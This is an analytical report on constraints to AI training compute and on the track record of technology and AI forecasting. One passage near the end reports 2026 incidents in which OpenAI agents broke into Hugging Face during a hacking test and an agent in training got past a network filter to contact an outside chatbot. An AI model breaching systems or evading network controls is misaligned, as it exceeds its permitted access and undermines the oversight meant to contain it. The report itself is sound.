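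Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or nearly 6 gigawatts.

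Epoch AI put American data centre capacity at about 40 gigawatts and expected it to reach 90 by 2030, with 60 going to ordinary computing and 30 to AI. If the largest company gets a third of the AI capacity and uses 80 percent of its share for one training run, that run has about 8 gigawatts. Nearly all of these numbers are judgements, which is why the final range for a run spread across linked sites is 2 to 45 gigawatts.

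The researchers estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, roughly 30 times as much as the largest known training set. Developers scale model size and data together, so 30 times the data supports a model 30 times larger and a training run that uses 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. If compute quadruples each year, data use doubles, and developers would run out of text in about five years. Adding images and video might allow runs ten times larger. The estimate excludes data generated by AI systems.

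This was a forecast of what is technically possible if companies are willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. It has held up so far, and developers have some slack, because growth of 3× a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 would be enough to reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again found that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue to 2030. It listed the most likely causes of a break in the trend as a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and large-scale automation of AI research, which would instead speed growth up.

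### Electricity and the largest sites

*AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, RAND, 2025) extrapolates the growth of chip supply and of training runs to estimate how much electricity each would require. If those trends continue, AI data centres worldwide could need 10 gigawatts of extra capacity in 2025, 68 gigawatts in total by 2027 and 327 by 2030. A single training run could need up to 1 gigawatt at one location by 2028 and 8 by 2030.

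The forecast for single sites was, if anything, too low. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, which is almost the forecast gigawatt two years early. RAND's worldwide forecast looks too high. Epoch AI put American AI capacity at about 5 gigawatts in 2025 and assumed that this was half of the world's, which implies a global total of about 10 gigawatts. If global computing power grows 2.5× a year and chips become about 1.4× more efficient each year, that total would reach only about 30 gigawatts by 2027, less than half of RAND's figure.

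An analyst can extend the record for the largest site in the same way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year. Doubling 946 megawatts four times gives

946 × 2^4 = 15,136 megawatts, or about 15 gigawatts, in September 2030.

A 15-gigawatt site would need more than twice the capacity of the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest power plant in the United States, and about 3 percent of the country's average electricity generation in 2023. In 2024 the nearly 300 data centres of Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the country, had a combined capacity of 5 gigawatts. By Epoch AI's conversion, 5 gigawatts running for about 300 days would train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so a 15-gigawatt site could do it in about 100 days.

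Forecasts of the largest AI data center's power capacity depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and at that pace it would reach 26 gigawatts in September 2030. Most other forecasts for 2030 are lower.

| Forecast | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| RAND, 2025, one training run at one site | Up to 8 gigawatts |
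| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, leading system in June | 9 gigawatts |
| Epoch AI with the Electric Power Research Institute, largest training run | 4 to 16 gigawatts |
| 946 megawatts, doubling every year | 15 gigawatts |
| 946 megawatts, doubling every 10 months | 26 gigawatts |

The 9-gigawatt system would also need 2 million chips and cost $200 billion, according to figures relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers thought a site relying on local power supply was unlikely to exceed 10 gigawatts. A site that started at 946 megawatts and doubled every year would pass that level in early 2030, so the worked example probably describes power spread over several sites.

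Developers can build data centres much faster than utilities can expand the grid. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in two years or less. Its 2024 study estimated that a new transmission line takes about ten years, that a new American power plant waits five years on average to connect to the grid, and that a large transformer takes up to two years to arrive. *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, a RAND paper (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025), lists 66 barriers to a large increase in electric load. Some developers avoid the queue by generating power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines at its first site in Memphis. Epoch AI expected this to be affordable, since by 2030 the power supply for a training run would cost about 40 percent as much as its chips. For the next few years, grid delays are more likely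 to change where developers build and how they get power than to stop them from building.

### Chips, money and data in late 2026

In 2024 AI chip makers were short of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, which joins the memory to processors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026, and memory makers had sold nearly all their output until then. Memory was still scarce in October 2025, when the largest supplier, SK Hynix, said that customers had already taken all of its production for 2026.

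The shortages have slowed the growth in supply but not stopped it. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge in 2023. Some suppliers are growing faster. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom, which makes chips with Google, shipped about 65 percent more of them. Because the newer chips were more powerful, the computing power it delivered doubled.

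Training compute has been growing 5× a year and chip supply about 2.5×, so the share of the world's AI compute used by the largest runs has doubled every year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, so even if they took all of it, their share could rise only 3.3 to 5 times, enough for about two more doublings. They could keep up the 5× growth for longer by moving compute from experiments to one large run, or by extending training time. But growth in training compute will probably fall towards 2.5× a year around the end of the decade unless chip production speeds up.

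Training and running AI models compete for the same chips. In a May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The industry has partly made up for this by using chips more efficiently. In the year to November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×.

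Companies' spending has kept pace with Epoch AI's earlier projection. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to spend $725 billion in 2026, up 77 percent, according to a Tom's Hardware report from that year. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current American output. Lohn and Musser's reasoning applies again, because spending on that scale would need enormous revenue from AI and the growth rate will almost certainly fall before 2030. Their error in 2022 suggests caution about concluding that AI progress will stall when spending growth slows.

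The remaining supply of training data is the hardest of these limits to estimate, because developers no longer publish how much they use. Based on Epoch AI's 2024 figures, text would run out around 2029. Since then, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own practice data. This eases the shortage in programming and mathematics but helps much less in fields where a computer can't check the answers.

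For security analysts, the limits on a rival may matter more than the limits on the leader. Scharre estimated in 2024 that American export controls, if fully effective, would make training about ten times as expensive by 2027 for a country restricted to older chips. He expected such a country to match leading models two to three years late. The hardware gap is large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Yet the best models that anyone can download, several of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by only about four months since January 2026. Smuggled chips, stockpiles, distillation and tuning for well-known tests may explain part of this. An analyst who had estimated the lag from chips alone would have overestimated it several times over.

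### How slower compute growth delays time horizons

None of these studies shows how much later a given ability would arrive. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived an answer for METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI systems complete half the time. They begin by assuming that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C:

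Y = F(A × C)

Researchers improve A by running experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The term with β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as the field advances. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency settles into growing λ/β times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experiments and training each take a fixed share of a company's research compute. Both then grow at the same rate, g, and

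growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1 percent. Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, and halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. These rates are on a logarithmic scale, so halving growth of 4× a year gives 2× a year. With the paper's estimates of 0.454 for γ and about 0.95 for λ/β, the multiplier is 0.89, so horizons have grown almost as fast as compute.

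Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models in each family share the same methods but differ in compute. On logarithmic axes, the horizons rose with compute in nearly straight lines, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups, or 95 percent after a correction for badly proportioned models. The researchers don't consider this decisive because they inferred most of the horizons from other test scores, they had only two families, and the lines flatten somewhat at the top.

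The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by the news site The Information. It assumes that the company's compute grows at about the usual rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50 percent success in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80 percent success, the one-month horizon comes seven years later than under that trend. If γ falls as compute rises, as the flattening suggests, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50 percent success grows from two years to seven.

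Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens at the slower rate. The table applies this slowdown to METR's more recent measurements, starting from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon doubles every four months until January 2028, then grows at half that rate.

| Horizon | No slowdown | Slowdown from 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | May 2027 | May 2027 | None |
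| One work-year | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 | 7 months |
| Ten work-years | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2031 | 20 months |
| A hundred work-years | Late 2030 | Mid-2033 | 33 months |

AI time horizons have grown faster than the trend Whitfill and colleagues started from, so they may reach one month before any slowdown begins. Forecasters can largely ignore compute limits if they think a month-long horizon is enough to automate AI research, but not if they think it takes a hundred work-years.

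The same acceleration is a problem for their model. The horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to about four. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute would also have had to grow much faster, but METR found that at Anthropic faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Reinforcement learning and AI's help with research probably contributed. The model leaves out AI's help because it treats compute as the only bottleneck in finding better algorithms. In a version that adds human researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, so the assumption matters little while people do the research, but it would matter a great deal if AI systems took over most of it.

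### The case that progress will slow

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has questioned whether the gains from reinforcement learning can continue. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models and found that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raised scores by about as much as letting a model compute 100 times longer before answering. He estimated that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

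Developers could accept such inefficient gains at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute. If pre-training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. Once both use 100, the same increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. xAI said in 2025 that it had already used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training.

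*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, at about the time natural text runs out. Progress that took six years at the recent pace would then take 20 to 25. This forecast applies only if AI has not crossed some crucial threshold by about 2030 and reasoning training does not produce new general abilities.

The counterargument is that developers have found ways around predicted limits before. Better chips, longer training runs and arithmetic that uses less energy let them do more computing with the available electricity. According to Epoch AI, computing power at the largest site has doubled every seven months and its electricity use every ten. This implies that compute per watt doubles about every 23 months, faster than the 34 months Epoch AI assumed in 2024. Companies also raised far more money than most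 analysts expected, and developers turned to reinforcement learning just as many people thought pre-training was giving smaller returns.

The record supports this reply up to the present, but the reply is weaker as a forecast. Each of these remedies has a limit. Developers can cut arithmetic from 16 bits to 8 and perhaps to 4, but not indefinitely, and they can turn a three-month training run into a nine-month one only once. Ord's argument also has not yet had a fair test, because he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the EA Forum. Epoch AI's capabilities index was still rising at its usual pace in September 2026. Compute growth will probably slow before 2030. A proportional slowdown in capabilities is much less certain, since capability growth sped up after 2024 without faster growth in training compute.

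### Which limits bend the curve and which could stop it

Shortages of chips, power and data would mostly slow the growth of training compute. Suppliers keep expanding, so if they fall behind demand, compute would still grow, but only as fast as supply. If growth fell from 5× a year to 2.5×, compute would double 43 percent fewer times a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the length of tasks AI can complete would then double every seven months if it had been doubling every four. Latency sets a firmer limit, but even the low estimate of that limit is 15 times larger than the training run Epoch AI expects by 2030.

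Limits on spending could slow the trend much more, because rising budgets account for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute. If developers froze their budgets, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5× a year, and the same horizon would double every 16 months. Growth in the largest training runs would stop only if budgets fell by about a third each year. That happened to AI funding in the 1970s and around 1990. Today such a fall would probably require a financial crisis or a collapse in demand for AI services, and none of these studies estimates how likely either is.

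A war or blockade that shut TSMC's factories in Taiwan would immediately cut off the supply of most new AI chips. Developers could still use their installed chips to keep training models of the current size and improving their methods. Defence planners already study such a conflict, and they are better placed than AI forecasters to judge its probability.

In 2026 AI companies also slowed their work for safety reasons, a limit that none of the forecasting models includes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and press reports, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) said that the company had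 paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an agent in training at OpenAI got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

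OpenAI had the chips, power and money to continue, so an analyst watching only those would have missed the pause. Epoch AI had named tight regulation as something that could break the trend, but it did not estimate how likely that was, and here the companies made the decisions themselves. A shortage that halves growth delays each later milestone more than the one before, whereas a two-week pause delays them all by about two weeks. If only one company stops, that delays the frontier by at most the time its closest rival needs to catch up.

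## How accurate past technology forecasts were, by method

Few AGI forecasts have reached their target dates, so the best evidence about forecasting methods comes from older predictions about other technologies. Some researchers asked panels of experts whether written predictions had come true, while others fitted curves to early price data and compared the curves with later prices. One project for the US defence department scored trend forecasts and expert forecasts by the same rule.

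### Expert predictions for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 meaning that the innovation had not arrived yet. About 45 percent had an average rating of 2 or lower and so counted as accurate, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a review for Open Philanthropy.

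Accuracy varied widely by field. The experts accepted about 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communications, but fewer than about half of those in every other field. The best-rated predictions included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap ground-based missile defence. Albright suggests that the computing and communications predictions did well because costs and capabilities in those fields were already following steady trends in 1967, which would mean that expert judgement worked best where forecasters could extend existing trends.

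Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the predictions, but only about half that many came true. Muehlhauser considered a kinder reading, that they meant only that each innovation had a good chance of happening. He rejected it because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and would have taken bets on them at odds implying probabilities as high as 83 percent, so they must have thought the main hundred were even more likely.

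*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found much higher accuracy for forecasts about ground warfare. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 predictions about 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the predictions, with at least four judging each one. A prediction counted as true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically advanced country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use. Judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

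Predictions about information technology were more accurate here too. Those about sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 time in 200, or about 1 time in 29 if half-right predictions counted as wrong. Predictions about weapons fired at visible targets were the least accurate, at 0.50.

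Even these scores are hard to interpret because of how the set was assembled. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another predicted that no ground or air platform would have one, so at least one of them was very likely to be right. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "X is possible if research succeeds" to "X will be available by 2020". Their results therefore can't show whether the forecasters were suitably confident.

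### Trend forecasts and expert forecasts compared

Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an American consulting firm, completed the largest study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team went through 300 documents, extracted 2,279 forecasts, found 2,092 specific enough to assess and checked 1,055 against later evidence. They also recorded nine attributes of each forecast, such as its method, subject and time horizon. In the journal article that followed, only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

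Forecasts from numerical trends were the most accurate, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess. Expert methods produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, but trend methods predicted the dates more accurately. This is plausibly because specialists know which projects are technically sound and who is funding them, but can't tell from this how fast the work will go, whereas a trend line includes a rate.

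Longer-range forecasts were also less accurate. According to Kott and Perconti, the journal article (Fye and colleagues, 2013) found that about 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those 11 or more years ahead. A forecast counted as a success if its predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, which is three years for a ten-year forecast.

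Trend forecasts may have been more accurate partly because of their subjects. Mullins's forecasters were predicting different events, and those who used trends needed subjects with good data. Forecasts about computers, robots and autonomous systems were more accurate than those about other technologies in the study, and computing at least provides plenty of numbers to extrapolate. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, says that very few studies can show what caused differences in accuracy, and he finds Mullins's comparison with random guessing unconvincing. Open Philanthropy funded a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which set out to check at least 400 long-range forecasts, but Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

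Experts have sometimes predicted dates well. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, predicts when a technology will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialised countries. Its own validation studies found that forecasts made ten years ahead were off, on average, by about three years in one direction or one year in the other. But the project apparently also relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30 percent.

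### How the scoring rule changes the result

Kott and Perconti's forecasters scored 76 percent at 20 to 30 years, while the Pentagon project found 14 percent at 11 years or more. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules for scoring predictions. If a 1996 prediction said some weapon would exist by 2020, the horizon is 24 years, so the 30 percent rule accepts any date from about 2013 to 2027. Kott and Perconti's main rule accepts any date up to 2020. Their more generous rule counts a prediction as correct if it pointed to a field where research has advanced and is still active.

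| What happened | Existed by 2020 | Promising research direction | Within 30 percent of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon arrived in 2001 | Right | Right, if research continued | Wrong |
| Weapon arrived in 2016 | Right | Right, if research continued | Right |
| Weapon arrived in 2025 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Still in the laboratory in 2030 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The forecasts Kott and Perconti assessed were 89 percent accurate under the generous rule. Counting every prediction that was at least half true gives 81 percent, and counting only those more than half true gives 73 percent. The generous rule suits a research manager deciding which fields to fund. It is nearly useless to a planner deciding when to deploy a defence, because a forecast could count as accurate even if the weapon always remained twenty years away.

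Vague wording leaves judges even more room. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have progressed to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A judge who thinks chess requires a high IQ could count Deep Blue and mark the forecast correct, while one who expects general intelligence would mark it wrong. Forecasters can also raise their scores by choosing easy subjects, and few studies include a baseline that would reveal this. An exception is a 1981 exercise on mental health care, in which forecasters predicted that nine developments would occur and nine would not, and were right about 13 of the 18. Coin tosses would do that well about one time in twenty.

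None of these studies counts technologies that forecasters failed to predict, so a forecaster who made one safe, correct prediction and missed everything else would score 100 percent. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation, since a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may face a catastrophic surprise.

### Extrapolating costs

Testing forecasts against price records avoids most of the problems with judges. In a procedure called hindcasting, a researcher picks a past year, forecasts later prices using only the data available by that year, and measures the error.

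Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared several formulas for forecasting cost on 62 technologies. The two best were Wright's law and a generalised version of Moore's law. The generalised Moore's law says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles. According to *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was close behind. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew linearly with the forecast horizon, at about 2.5 percent a year.

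Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart because production often grows at a steady rate, so it doubles at regular intervals. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found that Wright's law did only slightly better. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. For the same reason, AI forecasts based on time will tend to agree with those based on training compute while compute grows at a steady rate.

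### Farmer and Lafond's error formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much error to expect from this kind of extrapolation. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n. The drift is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shocks have a standard deviation K, which measures how irregular progress is. A forecaster continues the average trend from the latest value, y(t), so the forecast for τ years ahead is y(t) + μτ.

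A forecaster who fits a straight line through all the data assumes that each shock is temporary and that the cost will return to the line. In a random walk, shocks are permanent. A bad year moves the starting point for every later year, and errors build up even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. With m past yearly changes to estimate the drift from, the expected squared error, divided by K², is

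(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from errors in estimating the drift. The second term is larger than the first when the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record. The fraction in front corrects for estimating K from a small sample and is close to 1 for long records.

Solar panels make a good example. In 2013 a module cost 82 cents per watt. Prices had been falling by about 10 percent a year, so μ was −0.10, K was 0.15 and there were 33 yearly changes. The central forecast for 2023, ten years ahead, is

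0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) = 30 cents

The squared error in units of K² is 32/30 × (10 + 100/33) = 13.9. Multiplying its square root, 3.73, by K gives an error of 0.56 in the logarithm of the price. The forecaster should therefore expect to miss by a factor of about e^0.56, or 1.75, which gives a range of 17 to 53 cents. With only five yearly changes and the same K, the factor would be 3.2.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and household goods. They made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks are correlated, so that a good year tends to follow a good year and deviations build up faster. They added a correction for this, which matters more at longer horizons.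 Applied to solar modules, it gives these results:

| Years ahead | Central forecast, per watt | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 cents | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 5 | 50 cents | 1.5× | 1.6× |
| 10 | 30 cents | 1.8× | 2.1× |
| 20 | 11 cents | 2.4× | 3.3× |

After correcting for correlated shocks, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5 percent chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. If the shocks were independent, the chance would be under 2 percent, so a forecaster who ignored the correlation would be overconfident even with the right trend.

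For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than extrapolated, though there were fewer data to test this. Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 years of past changes. This could be an argument for using METR's long series rather than its recent, faster one, although the recent rates have predicted later AI results better so far.

The test also favors extrapolation because of how its technologies were selected. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. They chose which to drop using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. All 66 also had published cost histories, so the sample leaves out inventions that never reached the market. But experts did no better on nuclear power. For several decades,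 they underestimated its cost in the United States by a factor of about three.

### From a cost curve to the arrival of AGI

Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Mullins all found that forecasts were more accurate for information technology or computing, the field AI belongs to, than for other fields. This modestly supports extrapolating trends in compute and chip prices. Forecasts of AGI are different because they try to predict when a threshold will be crossed.

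Farmer and Lafond's formula can give a rough estimate of the uncertainty in such a date. If a quantity grows by μ a year on a logarithmic scale, an error of one μ in its level shifts the date it reaches a threshold by about a year. The typical error in the date is therefore K/|μ| multiplied by the square root of the expression above. Among the fastest-improving technologies in the data, K/|μ| ranged from about 0.5 for transistors to 1 for DNA sequencing. METR's time horizons go back about seven years. If time horizons are as irregular as those technologies, a forecast that AI will reach some horizon in four years would typically be off by 1.5 to 3 years, or by 2 to 4 if shocks are correlated. Nobody has tested the formula on time horizons, and it is least reliable for records this short.

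That range covers only uncertainty about when the curve reaches a given point. Choosing a different point can shift the date by more than three years, so the choice adds about as much uncertainty as the statistical error.

Extrapolating a trend to predict when a threshold will be crossed works best when both use the same measure. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their 1995 textbook. They extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would surpass Kasparov in 1997. Simon and Newell had forecast a computer champion for 1967 without extrapolating a trend. The comparison is a little unfair because Russell and Norvig were looking only two years ahead. They also had an advantage that AGI forecasters lack, since chess players and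 programs are rated on the same scale and the threshold was therefore known. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think most other AI forecasts did poorly, perhaps because they aimed at vaguer targets, such as general machine intelligence, that have no accepted measure.

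## AI forecasts checked against what happened

Since about 2021, forecasters have also made many checkable predictions about AI itself, mostly about test scores a year or two ahead. This record is short and does not cover the arrival of AGI, but it is long enough to show whether each kind of forecaster has tended to overestimate or underestimate progress.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy. Superforecasters usually start from base rates, so the tournament was nearly a direct contest between forecasting from precedent and forecasting by people who follow a field closely. The organisers asked 172 questions and rewarded both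 accuracy and persuasive argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, on questions too far in the future for anyone to show they were wrong.

Answers to 38 of the questions were known by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four concerned AI. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY a test of reading long passages. The fourth question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability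 each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
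| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, so they were off by ten years and five.

Well-calibrated forecasters are surprised upwards about as often as downwards, so the probability they give to a result at least as high as the real one should average about 50 percent. Across the four results, the superforecasters averaged 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent. If the results had been independent, well-calibrated forecasters would average 9.7 percent or less about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6 percent or less about once in 25. But the same improvement in language models drove all four results. If they are counted as a single surprise, the superforecasters gave it about a one-in-ten chance and the experts about one in four. Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so, but this is weaker evidence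 than four separate failures would be.

On climate technology, the superforecasters' more cautious predictions were closer than the experts'. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Experts also expected more progress in AI, where that made them less wrong than superforecasters. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

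Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. This is a good result for trend extrapolation, but it covers all subjects together and doesn't show how well the rule did on AI alone.

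Forecasters had been similarly cautious in 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI test scores on a platform called Hypermind. They expected a top score of 12.7 percent on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022, but Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent, up from a previous record of 7 percent. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who missed that result initially gave only a 5 percent chance of scores above 55 percent by 2024. A version of GPT-4 reached 69.6 percent by June 2023.

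Steinhardt then made his own forecast by listing sources of improvement, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and estimating how many points each would add. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both fairly close to the middle. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks his forecast level with that of the Metaculus crowd, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and, last, Hypermind. He was grading himself on only two tests, and he admits that he forgot to count the gain from more pre-training data. Even so, forecasting from the details of the case worked here because he turned them into numbers and allowed a wide margin of error.

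### Forecasts for 2025

At the turn of 2025, the website AI Digest asked the public to predict the year's AI progress, and 421 people answered. They were a self-selected group. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The review of their forecasts, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, gives these results for five tests of skills relevant to AI research:

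| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

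The forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. They did much better than the 2022 participants, although they looked only a year ahead and already expected fast progress. Their worst forecast was on hacking, the tested skill that matters most to security planners. Some said they had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, and others had judged by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend.

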